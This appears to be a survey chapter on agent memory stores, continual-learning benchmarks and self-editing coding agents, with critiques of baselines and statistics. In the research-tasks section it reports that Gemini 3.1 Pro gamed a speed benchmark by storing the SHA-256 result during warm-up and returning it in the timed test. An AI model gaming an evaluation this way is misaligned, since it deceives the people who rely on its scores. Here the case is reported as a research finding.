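Some damage appears only after a store has grown. Song and colleagues ran Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank through 400 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. They froze the stores at intervals and tested the agents on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on 50 unseen tasks. Both stores helped at first, but both agents later scored below the same model without a store, and this happened earlier on the unseen tasks.

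By the end of the experiment, Agent Workflow Memory held 270 entries and ReasoningBank held 665. New entries may have crowded useful older ones out of the search results, or the agents may have kept retrieving false lessons. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Song and colleagues' own system, Hippo, merges lessons. A model compares each new lesson with the most similar stored entries and discards duplicates. If two lessons conflict, it writes a replacement that states when each piece of advice applies, and deletes the old entry. All other entries keep their exact wording.

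One WebArena task asked which customer of an online shop had completed the most orders. Some attempts produced the advice to add up the figures in a report on order counts, and another produced the advice to count only orders marked "Complete". These were merged into one entry, which was to use the report only when orders of every status count, and otherwise to filter by status. On the next task, which asked for the customer with the second-most completed orders, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts with this entry and in two of eight without any stored experience.

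After 400 coding tasks, Hippo held 83 entries and solved 86 percent of the old tasks and 82 percent of the unseen ones. A version that only added entries solved 72 and 66 percent. The differences are seven and eight tasks out of 50, and the test used a single task order, so their exact size is uncertain.

On WebArena, merging made less difference, perhaps because each site has its own store and fewer than 190 tasks.

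| Version of Hippo | WebArena success (%) |
|---|---|
| No store | 64.2 |
| Lessons from single attempts, only added | 61.3 |
| Lessons from comparing eight attempts, only added | 70.1 |
| The same lessons, with entries freely rewritten | 54.6 |
| The same lessons, merged with stated conditions | 72.9 |

Most of the gain came from comparing attempts before writing a lesson. When the model could freely edit any related entry, the agent scored almost 10 points lower than it did with no store. ACE had earlier reported a similar loss when a model rewrote a whole store at once.

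### Rules that return after deletion

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that deleting a false rule may not remove the error. While the rule is in the store, it shapes the agent's actions, and the software saves the resulting trajectories. A model that later draws lessons from those trajectories can write the same false rule again.

The direct evidence for this loop is weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that retrieved it succeeded less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules derived from trajectories that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. But they acknowledge that rules about hard tasks would show the same pattern even if all the rules were correct.

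A separate test measured the immediate effect of false rules on 30 AppWorld tasks. The success rate was 23 percent with no rules, 40 percent with useful rules and 20 percent with false ones. The 3-point loss is about one task, so the test is much stronger evidence that useful rules help than that false ones hurt.

The proposed repair is to store only trajectories and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent can read similar trajectories directly, or a model can use them to write action patterns, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. The software discards this guidance once the task is over. To choose among the four options, it computes a score for each option $\mu$:

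$$\text{score}(\mu) = \hat r_\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_\mu}}$$

$\hat r_\mu$ is the option's average result on similar past tasks, minus a small penalty for any extra model call. $N$ is the number of similar tasks consulted, $n_\mu$ is how many of them used that option, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favors options the agent has rarely tried.

Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice episodes before the final test on held-out tasks. The table compares discarding the guidance with saving it for later retrieval. WebShop is a simulated online store, and all figures are success rates in percent.

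| Model and test | No store | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3 | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4 | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Saving the guidance eliminated the store's benefit for Llama-4-Scout and reduced it for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The paper's title still overstates the general finding. A store that held only condensed rules usually did worse than a store of raw trajectories, but it beat the no-store agent in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The worst result came from ExpeL with Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, where the agent solved 7.2 percent of the tasks, compared with 29.3 percent without a store.

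The repair's advantage over raw trajectories is also less certain than the main result suggests. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang and colleagues tried eight other settings for how many records to retrieve and how strongly to discount old results. On WebShop, these settings scored between 44.7 and 50.0 percent, all below the plain trajectory store's 50.7 percent. On ALFWorld, they scored between 86.0 and 92.0 percent, all above the plain store's 84.4 percent. The default settings scored highest in every comparison, but the comparisons used the same held-out tasks as the main result. If the researchers chose the defaults because of those scores, the main result is too high.

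### Interference between old and new tasks

Correct entries can do harm when an agent moves from one kind of task to another. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, gave an agent 200 practice tasks of type A, then 200 of type B, and kept the same store throughout. In ALFWorld, type A tasks were to put an object somewhere, and type B tasks required cleaning the object first. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, type A tasks involved reaching objects, picking them up and opening doors, and type B tasks were to find an object.

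The researchers measured how earlier practice on A affected later performance on B, which they call forward transfer:

$$\text{FWT}(A \to B) = \text{Acc}_B(\text{A, then B}) - \text{Acc}_B(\text{B only})$$

The table shows success rates on type B tasks, in percent.

| Store | ALFWorld, B only | ALFWorld, A then B | BabyAI, B only | BabyAI, A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 54 | 49 | 49 |
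| Raw trajectories | 80.5 | 71.0 | 53.5 | 46.0 |
| Lessons, bundled by episode | 65.5 | 72.0 | 46.0 | 55.0 |
| Lessons, stored separately | 55.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 |
| Separate lessons, searched again every four steps | 79.5 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 45.5 |

When the agent stored raw trajectories, practice on A lowered its score on B in both environments. A trajectory for putting a bowl on the fridge goes straight from picking it up to placing it, so an agent that copies it on a task that also requires cleaning will skip that step. In ALFWorld, success dropped by 26 points on tasks that the agent had failed without a store and rose slightly on the others. An agent that already knows what to do can more easily ignore a misleading example.

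Bundled lessons transferred better than raw trajectories, but forward transfer alone can mislead. Separately stored lessons had the highest forward transfer in BabyAI, at 15 points, because the agent had scored so badly with them after practice on B alone. It still scored slightly lower than with no store. In ALFWorld, by contrast, raw trajectories kept most of their benefit despite the interference.

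Practice on B could also lower the agent's performance on A. With separately stored lessons in BabyAI, success on type A fell from 75.5 to 65.5 percent after practice on B, below the 70 percent the agent achieved without a store. Nothing had been deleted, but the type B episodes had filled the store with nearly identical advice about searching a grid, and the agent was given this advice on type A tasks too. With bundled lessons, success on type A was only 65.5 percent before practice on B and didn't change afterward.

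Each figure for an agent with a store averages two runs of 100 test tasks, so chance could easily produce a difference of 5 points. The large losses are probably real, but the results are too noisy to establish which design is generally best. For example, searching again during an episode worked very well for type B in ALFWorld but didn't help it in BabyAI.

### Outdated experience

A lesson can also become false because the world changes, as happened with the old price column in Continual Learning Bench. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system and a course registration system, with 352 tasks and 26 unannounced changes. A change might move a directory of delivery records but leave the delivery rules the same. The agent then has to correct its note about the directory without losing its notes about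 the rules.

Huang and colleagues tested 20 models, each with and without saved experience. The models averaged 18 out of 100 without experience and 60 with it. On the first task after a change, agents with experience scored 36. Part of the gain from experience comes from the test design, because each application limits how much an agent can explore, which makes it hard to rediscover everything on each task.

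The agents were slow to revise their notes. After the first affected task, even the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, had correctly recorded only 38 percent of the new information. In 487 cases where an agent's notes had been right before the change, the share of changed facts that the notes had right rose from 21 to 65 percent over the first four affected tasks. Notes on facts that hadn't changed stayed about 90 percent correct. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because certain tasks didn't reveal what had changed.

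When a directory's path changes, an agent can find the new path, finish its task and leave the old path in its notes. GPT-5.5 used its tools more than usual on the first task after a change but made slightly fewer attempts to write to its store. A test that measured only task success would not detect the outdated note until it caused a failure.

Huang and colleagues didn't test any repairs. Deleting records based on their later results should eventually remove an outdated entry, but only after it has contributed to several failures. Hippo's merging could replace the entry as soon as a new lesson contradicts it, although Song and colleagues didn't test merging on facts that change.

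### Which repairs beat having no store

Two of the repairs beat an agent without a store in a direct comparison. Writing guidance on demand and then discarding it raised the success rate in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 19 points on average. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the eight alternative settings also beat the no-store agent, so this result doesn't depend on the default settings. Hippo kept outperforming the no-store agent on both old and unseen coding tasks, while the two rival stores did worse than that agent. However, the no-store agent in the long sequence didn't get the extra computation that Hippo uses for its eight attempts per task.

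Xiong and colleagues found that agents did better with filtered experience than with unfiltered experience or a small fixed set of examples. They never ran an agent with an empty store, so their results don't show how the agents would have done with no examples.

Tang and colleagues list scores for agents without a store. With GPT-4o, one such agent scored 18.1 percent on WebArena, while theirs scored 39.2 percent. But the entries for those agents cite earlier papers, and the comparison doesn't include the new agent with its store switched off, so differences in the surrounding software could account for much of the gap. The best evidence that trying to refute lessons helps is therefore the comparison with weaker versions of the same store.

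### Tests that can reveal the damage

A short test would have missed the decline in Song and colleagues' long sequence, and both rival stores would have appeared to help. No fixed number of tasks is always enough, because a store that adds five entries per task fills up faster than one that adds a single entry. If snapshots of the store show the gain still growing at the end of a test, performance could still decline later.

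The held-out tasks should include both old and new kinds of task. If the BabyAI agents had been tested only on type B, separately stored lessons would have appeared to transfer best, and the 10-point loss on type A would have gone unnoticed.

To test for outdated experience, researchers need to change some facts during the run and leave related ones unchanged. They should score the first affected task separately from later ones, since an average over the whole run can hide a sharp temporary drop. They should also check the agent's notes as well as its answers, to see whether it has corrected the old entry or only worked around it.

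Near-miss tasks, on which a stored lesson looks relevant but shouldn't apply, are the easiest to leave out of a test because benchmarks rarely contain them. Retrieval is often wrong on them. Hippo's selection step still chose a lesson 38 percent of the time on WebArena when the store held none from a task with the same template. Some of those lessons may have been useful, so the test has to compare results with and without the store.

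Ruling out rare harm takes many near-miss tasks. If a lesson causes a failure with probability $p$ on each task, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-p)^n$. A lesson that passes all 16 of Tang and colleagues' designed counterexamples could therefore still have a failure rate of up to 17 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 5 percent would take 59 tasks without a failure.

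One test sequence could cover all of this for the shop's agent. After several hundred questions, the researcher changes the code for canceled orders from 9 to 12 and leaves the amounts in cents. The agent then gets new revenue questions, some old questions about shipping, and a question about supplier invoices in dollars. A copy of the agent that stores no experience answers the same questions.

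## What recent models gain over many rounds of experience

The largest gains on held-out tasks come from agents that wrote programs for themselves and kept improving them. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models over 20 rounds of chess, some of them also on Go and Hex, and six models over 40 rounds of the dungeon game NetHack. The models' weights stayed fixed, and every game began with an empty conversation. Only a folder of Python tools, strategies and notes, which the paper calls artifacts, carried over to later games. Most of the researchers work at Meta, and they tested none of Meta's own models.

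### Practice games and held-out games

In the main experiment, called hard chess, each round had 16 training games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. The same model then read the records of those games, along with a stronger Stockfish's evaluation of every move, and revised its folder. The software rejected revisions that failed to load or run.

At every checkpoint, the agent also played 12 held-out games against opponents from the training range and 12 against a stronger opponent. The model never saw these games or their scores when it revised the folder. The table shows held-out scores as percentages, with a draw counting as half a win. The later chess scores are averages over the last five checkpoints.

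| Game | Model | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chess | Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 |
| Hard chess | Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| Hard chess | GPT-5.6 Sol | near 0 | 36.9 |
| Go, 5 × 5 board | Claude Fable 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Go, stronger opponent | Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 50 |
| Go, 5 × 5 board | Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 10–25 |
| Hex, 6 × 6 board | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 77.5 |
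| Hex, stronger opponent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1 | 78.1 |

Several other models stayed near their starting scores in chess, and a few declined. Gains were generally smaller or less consistent against stronger opponents than within the training range.

The starting scores in chess come from only 12 games each, so Fable 5's 37.5 has a standard error of up to 14 points. Fable 5's gain in chess is about 2.4 standard errors, and Opus 5's is about 3. Fable 5's 60-point gain in Go is nearly 5 standard errors, so luck in the test games can hardly explain the whole pattern. But each model apparently went through each game only once, and a single run is little evidence of how reliably a model improves. Opus 5 improved substantially in Go until the last checkpoint, when it made an error in one of its tools and its score dropped sharply.

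"Held-out" also has a narrow meaning here. Every chess game starts from the same position, so a held-out game is a new game against a familiar kind of opponent. In one training game, GPT-5.6 Sol made a bad queen move on its third turn and then added it to a list of moves to avoid. Two checkpoints later, the agent reached the same position in a held-out game and played a better move. When Singh and colleagues deleted the entry, later versions of the agent's program made the bad move again. This alteration test shows that the entry changed the agent's behavior, but it helps only when that exact position recurs.

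In NetHack, the agents played ten new games at each checkpoint, and only Claude Opus 5.5 improved clearly. Its average score rose from about 2,000 over the first three checkpoints to about 5,800 over the last five. The other five models' scores on the same games mostly stayed flat or declined, so easier games probably don't explain the improvement. However, Opus 5.5 started far ahead of the others, and its scores varied widely. At checkpoint 10, three of the ten games accounted for 69 percent of its total score.

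### What the agents carried forward

In chess, the most successful agents wrote chess engines, programs that look several moves ahead. GPT-5.6 Sol chose its moves without an engine at checkpoint 0. It wrote one in the first revision, and by checkpoint 18 the engine chose every move in a game it won. Fable 5 also wrote an engine and revised it after specific mistakes. After throwing away winning positions, it changed how the engine treats repeated positions, which can end a game in a draw. After failing to win from a winning endgame position, it gave the engine more search time in endgames.

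An agent can write a chess engine without any experience of chess games. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the value of experience from that of the computation spent on analyzing it and building artifacts. They suggest a control in which the agent gets the same budget for revising its folder but no feedback from games. If that agent also reached 73 percent, the training games would have contributed nothing. Another useful control would be to simply tell the agent to write an engine before the first game.

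The store would still be useful in that case. The agent at checkpoint 0 could already write temporary tools during a game, but it had only 64 model calls to build them and finish playing, and an unfinished game counted as a loss. An agent that inherits a working engine doesn't have to build one again within that limit, and Fable 5 also stored a helper that plays several moves per call. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finishing more games.

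### Gain per dollar of learning

Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain on held-out games per unit of learning cost:

$$P_T = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

$S_T$ is the held-out score at checkpoint $T$. $C_T$ is the total spent up to then on training games and revisions, including rejected revisions but not held-out games. The result is in points per 1,000 dollars.

This ratio has an obvious defect. Once an agent stops improving, its costs keep rising, so its plasticity falls the longer the experiment continues. The researchers therefore fit a curve to the scores and measure plasticity at the point where most of the improvement has happened:

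$$\hat S(C) = S_0 + A\,\frac{C^h}{C^h + C_{50}^h}, \qquad P^{\text{sat}} = \frac{\hat S(C^*) - S_0}{C^*}$$

The curve starts at $S_0$ and levels off at $S_0 + A$. The agent has made half of its total gain at a cost of $C_{50}$, and $h$ determines how sudden the rise is. The agent has made 90 percent of its gain at $C = 9^{1/h}\,C_{50}$, which is three times $C_{50}$ when $h = 2$. $C^*$ is the cost at the first checkpoint where the curve has reached 90 percent. If the rise to that level is below 10 points, the researchers set plasticity to zero.

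Claude Opus 5.5's NetHack scores were rescaled so that about 214 became 0 and about 6,527 became 100. The fitted curve passed 90 percent of its rise at checkpoint 11, when the agent had gained 66.25 points at a cost of $1,072.73. The agent's plasticity is therefore 66.25 / 1.07273, or about 62 points per $1,000.

Averaged over chess, Go and Hex, the learning rates in points per $1,000 were 298 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 233 for Claude Opus 5, 57 for Claude Fable 5, 14 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Fable 5 ended with the highest fitted score but learned at less than a fifth of Sol's rate. At these rates, a 30-point gain would cost about $100 with Sol and $530 with Fable 5.

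Neither measure can replace the other. An agent that gains 12 points for $40 and then stops improving has a plasticity of 300, while one that gains 40 points for $700 has a plasticity of 57, though most users would prefer the second agent after a year of use. Plasticity also depends on prices. If a company halves a model's price, the model's plasticity doubles without any change in how it learns. And because the fitted curve can't fall, a zero can mean either that an agent learned nothing or that it got worse.

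Plasticity also varies between games. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity on the board games, but its NetHack score fell from about 570 points to 420.

### Three ways to fail with a full folder

To find out where learning broke down, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro examine each mistake and assign it to one of three categories:

- No saved artifact addressed the problem.
- A suitable artifact existed, but the agent didn't use it.
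- The agent used a suitable artifact and still made the mistake.

In chess, models differed widely in how often they used artifacts. GPT-5.6 Luna used none on about 98 percent of the moves where one was relevant, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used none on 87 percent. Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol used none on only 2 to 6 percent. These four made about 0.16 mistakes per relevant move, compared with 0.38 for the other models.

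Among the four, between 83 and 99 percent of the remaining mistakes happened while an artifact was in use. These percentages alone can't show whether the engine is bad or the agent applies it badly, because an agent that uses its engine on nearly every move will make nearly all of its mistakes while using it. Singh and colleagues leave that question open.

Using artifacts is often not enough for an agent to improve. In Go, Opus 4.8 went from using artifacts successfully on about 60 percent of relevant moves to about 93 percent, but its held-out score fell well below its starting level.

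Some agents also saved bad advice or failed to enforce good advice. GPT-5.6 Luna kept running out of model calls, so it eventually saved a note to play the first legal move on the list. In one held-out game it followed this advice throughout, lost a knight on move 3 and allowed checkmate on move 13. GPT-5.5 kept adding rules against capturing a certain pawn early, but it used its list of prepared opening moves before checking the rules. At checkpoint 20 it still made the forbidden capture and lost the game.

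### Experience in AI research tasks

Research tasks vary more than board games, where the rules are fixed and one good program helps in every game. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, such as speeding up a piece of software or improving a machine-learning model within 2 to 12 hours. Most of the researchers work at Meituan, which develops LongCat-2.0, one of the models tested.

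The first experiment measured the value of experience within a task. Halfway through, a fresh agent received a copy of the original agent's current solution, without the conversation, notes or code comments. The experiment then compared the next version that each agent saved. The agent with experience did better for six of the seven models, by between 0.04 (Claude Opus 4.7) and 0.15 (LongCat-2.0). For Kimi-K2.7-Code, experience lowered the average result by 0.01, although it helped on 17 tasks and harmed on 10.

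This is evidence about memory within an episode, because the task was still in progress. The comparison also stops at the first new version, when the fresh agent has had little time to understand the code, so the difference may shrink later.

The second experiment tested transfer between tasks. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from its best attempt at one task and received that file when it attempted other tasks of the same broad type. The table shows the change in score for five of the models over 19 tasks, each attempted three times.

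| Model | Change in average score | Change in best score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.093 | +0.071 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.063 | +0.022 |
| GLM-5.2 | +0.040 | +0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.001 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.017 | +0.003 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero in 13 of its 57 attempts without lessons and in none of its attempts with them. Raising those 13 scores to 0.4 each would account for its whole gain. Its lessons stressed checking constraints, verifying results and undoing failed changes. A one-sentence instruction to do these things might have worked just as well, but the researchers didn't test one.

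All of these gains may be somewhat overestimated. Li and colleagues kept only tasks where earlier attempts had left every model room to improve, then used those same attempts as the baseline. This creates the same kind of selection bias that affects the 35-point rise in *VibeMemBench*.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result includes a case of cheating. It had learned from its source task that it could fake a demanding computation. When it had to speed up SHA-256, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints, it stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test. This raised its best score on that task by 0.62, or 0.03 when averaged over all 19 tasks. Without that increase, Gemini's best scores would have fallen by about 0.03 on average. An experience store can spread tricks for fooling the grader as well as useful methods.

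The researchers also compared a file of lessons with access to the entire workspace of the earlier task. The lessons worked better for all three models tested. Task selection can't explain the difference, because both conditions used new attempts.

Experience can also make an agent search too narrowly. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystify the Role of Memory in Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, added a memory of past debugging to two kinds of agent. The memory helped an agent that improved one solution step by step, because the agent repeated fewer mistakes. For an agent that explored many solutions in parallel, memory made the procedure more stable but the solutions less varied, which could lead to a worse final result. In a few of Li and colleagues' trajectories, retained experience also kept an agent using a mediocre approach.

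### Professional work without a reset baseline

Benchmarks can let agents accumulate experience without showing whether it helps. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 five-level tasks drawn from the work of 89 professions. In one task, a chip engineer reviews the cost of an upgrade, diagnoses a bug, repairs it, checks security and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and it keeps its saved notes and skills across all 120 tasks.

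The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2 percent of the levels with one submission per level. It passed 47.7 percent in a second run, where the software named the type of error after a failed submission and allowed one revision. Across 17 systems, the median gain was 5.3 points. This gain combines the effects of better feedback and an extra attempt, so it doesn't measure what agents retained from earlier tasks. The paper states that measuring retention would require a matched run that resets the agent's saved knowledge before each task.

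Agents also passed later levels at higher rates. In the single-submission run, the median system passed level 2 on 50 percent of the tasks where it had passed level 1, and level 5 on 75 percent of those where it had passed level 4. These rates could rise without any learning, because the tasks on which agents reach later levels tend to be easier. Suppose an agent learns nothing and has a 90 percent chance of passing each level on half the tasks and a 30 percent chance on the other half. It will pass 60 percent of first levels, 75 percent of the second levels it reaches and 84 percent of the third levels it reaches.

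### Puzzles that return with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) does include a reset baseline. Its tasks come from ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that turns one colored grid into another. The agent sees each of 25 puzzles eight times, with gaps in between and a new grid each time, so it benefits from saving a puzzle's rule but not its answer. It is penalized one unit for each wrong answer or requested example, and 16 units for failing a puzzle.

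After this stream, the agent faces new grids for the same 25 puzzles and 100 puzzles it has never seen. If $U$ is the average cost with the store and $U_0$ the cost for the same agent with its memory wiped before each puzzle, the share saved is

$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

The table compares two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

| Model and method | Share saved, familiar puzzles | Share saved, new puzzles |
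|---|---|---|
| GLM, agent software as shipped | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| GLM, told to save a tested program per puzzle | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| GLM, automatic replay of old examples | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| GLM, automatic program library | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Qwen, automatic program library | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Qwen, weights trained during the stream | 0.57 | 0.29 |

When the GLM agent decided for itself what to store, it did worse than simple software that stored every paid-for example and showed it again. The agent's saving was 0.12, with a 95 percent interval that includes zero. Detailed instructions to write, check and reuse a program for each puzzle raised its saving to 0.74. The same instructions barely helped Qwen, which saved 0.03, perhaps because it couldn't write or apply the programs well enough.

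None of the stores clearly helped with new puzzles. Training Qwen's weights did, but Qwen was learning to imitate GLM, a stronger model that had the expert instructions. Part of the gain therefore came from GLM's knowledge, so the result doesn't show that Qwen would have improved as much from its own experience. The three researchers, who work at Unify, the AI company behind the benchmark, cite the result to argue for more research on learning through weights.

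The researchers also tested GPT-6 Luna with agent software that anyone can download, and the programs' memory stores failed for different reasons. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post on the study, reports that hermes-agent loaded its stored skills almost every time a puzzle returned, but these contained only general advice and produced almost no savings. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes another program that had stored the right rule but chose which six entries to show the model before receiving the puzzle. The model received the rule on only 40 of the 154 returns where it was available.

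### Anthropic's experiments with reviewed notes

An agent that takes notes during a task has to guess what will matter later. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) proposes "dreaming", in which the model reviews old records between sessions, reorganizes its notes and corrects mistakes. Anthropic sells the Claude models used in these experiments, so it has an interest in showing that their memory works.

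*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the work, describes a case from the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles. During a review, Claude checked the note against the original record and corrected it. It later got through that part of the game.

The same report compares several models on Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one of the game's badges, while Claude Fable 5 kept nine files and won four. Opus 5.5 finished the game. This shows that newer models are more selective about what they save, but they are also better at almost everything else, so without a run in which Fable 5 had no memory, there is no way to tell how much its nine files contributed.

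Anthropic's test on company documents has a clearer baseline. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that Claude Opus 5 met 61 percent of the grading criteria with both a search tool and a wiki built from the documents, and 53 percent with search alone. The test had only 25 questions, and building the wiki took extra computation. On another task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki brought no clear gain. The wiki was built from company documents rather than the agent's own experience, so this result supports organizing information in advance more than learning from finished tasks.

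### Which models, tasks and feedback go with gains

The strongest models gain the most in some tests but not in others. In chess, the strongest models improved greatly, while weaker ones had more room to improve but mostly didn't. In the AI research tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the lowest starting score and gained the most from written lessons. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, found that memory helped models of middling ability and made the strongest ones worse, although most of its results come from one run per model.

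The difference may come from the kind of help the models needed. The chess agents had to build something valuable themselves, which takes a capable model, whereas DeepSeek only needed to follow a few sensible precautions it had been neglecting. A strong model that already takes those precautions has little to gain from reading about them. A company that changes models therefore needs to test its store again, even if the store helped last year's model.

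Saved programs worked better than saved advice in these studies. An agent can test a program before saving it, then run it to find a good chess move or solve a puzzle that comes up again. With general advice, the model still has to work out the answer. But a program is useful only while the task keeps the same form, and the ARC programs barely helped with unfamiliar puzzles.

Detailed feedback doesn't seem essential. Chess agents received an expert verdict on every move, whereas Go and Hex agents got only simple measurements, such as captured stones or a missed immediate win, and some of them still improved by 40 points or more. NetHack agents had no expert feedback, and only one of six improved clearly. The games differ in many other ways, so a proper test would use the same game and vary only the feedback.

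All of these games gave the agent an objective score, which many office tasks lack. Singh and colleagues also started each game with a new folder, so their results don't show whether an agent that has practiced chess would learn Go faster.

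## Agents that rewrite their own code and instructions

The chess and Go agents in the previous section could write any program into their folder, but the software that ran them stayed as the researchers had written it. Other agents can edit that software too. For example, after a wrong answer about revenue, the shop's agent could rewrite its query tool to show the unit of every amount, or change its own instructions for writing notes. The model's weights remain fixed. The surrounding software scores each edited version on a set of tasks, and the versions that score well produce the next round of edits.

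### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their search begins with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats four steps 80 times:

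1. The software picks a parent from an archive of all working agents so far. High-scoring agents with few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. A model reads the parent's logs from benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

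The archive lets the search continue from an agent that isn't currently the best. Two ancestors of the most successful agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always edited the latest version made very little progress.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 percent. Some of the new features were better tools, such as one for viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another let the agent attempt a task several times and had a model choose the best attempt. Part of the 30-point gain may therefore come from extra attempts, which the original agent could also have made.

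A rising score in such a search can support three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The final agent is better on unseen tasks | Starting agent and final agent, on tasks that played no part in the search |
| Past records helped produce it | The same search with and without access to the records |
| The improved agent is a better improver | Old and new improver, each editing the same starting agent with the same budget |

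### Why the winning score is too high

*Darwin Gödel Machine* also reports a search on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The success rate rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used to score candidates, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, a gain almost a third smaller.

One likely reason is that the winner tends to be lucky as well as good, a bias that also affects the best of ten store variants. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for aircraft-wing design, notes that this bias grows with the number of candidates and the size of the errors in their scores. Self-editing agents add a second problem. They base their edits on logs from the scored tasks, so a new feature may suit those tasks in particular.

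An agent may score lower on the full benchmark because the extra tasks are harder, even if its score on the smaller set wasn't inflated. In a later search on Polyglot, the starting agent scored 14.0 percent on the 50-task subset and 8.4 percent on the full set. The final agents scored 34.0 and 26.7 percent, so the gain was 20.0 points on the subset and 18.3 on the full set. To measure inflation, researchers need to run both the starting and final agents on both sets.

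In extreme cases, none of the measured gain carries over to new data. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had a coding agent search for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent saw how well each method predicted the scores of six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

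The remedy is to divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets. The agent may read its logs from the training tasks. The software uses validation scores to choose a winner, then runs that winner on the test tasks. *EvoPolicyGym* (2026), which has agents write and revise programs that act in simulated environments, uses 16 cases to choose a version and 32 others for the final score, and hides both sets from the agent while it works. Choosing a winner this way still inflates its validation score, but not its test score, provided nobody uses the test results to choose again.

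Separate sets of cases don't help if the score measures the wrong thing. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes two pools of programs written for a genomics task without any rounds of revision. In one pool, choosing the top scorer on a simplified test from larger samples of programs led to lower scores on the full benchmark. One program did extremely well on the simplified test but badly on the full benchmark, and larger samples were more likely to include it. New cases from the same simplified test could have favored it again.

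### Scores on unseen tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine reads the logs and proposes features using a procedure that its designers wrote for coding and that it can't edit. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. Its program contains a task agent, which solves problems, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The rules for choosing parents and scoring candidates stay fixed in the main experiments. The researchers ran each search five times and report medians with 95 percent intervals.

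In one experiment, the agents wrote reward functions, which define the goal a simulated four-legged robot is trained to meet. During the search, the only task was to make the robot walk forward. In the test, the agents had to write a function that trains the robot to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping. The median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436), compared with 0.348 for a standard function that rewards height directly. This is good evidence of improvement on a new task, although both tasks used the same robot.

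In another experiment, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted or rejected a paper, and accuracy rose from 0.0 to 0.710 (interval 0.590 to 0.750). The researchers point out that the starting agent scored zero because its answers had the wrong format, so the gain looks larger than it is. Random guesses in the correct format would score about 0.5. An existing AI reviewer scored 0.630, which is within the interval for the new agents.

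The researchers then tested whether improvements accumulate from one search to the next. They let agents from the searches on papers and robots continue for 200 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The best agents scored 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720) on test problems, compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for searches that began with the original agent.

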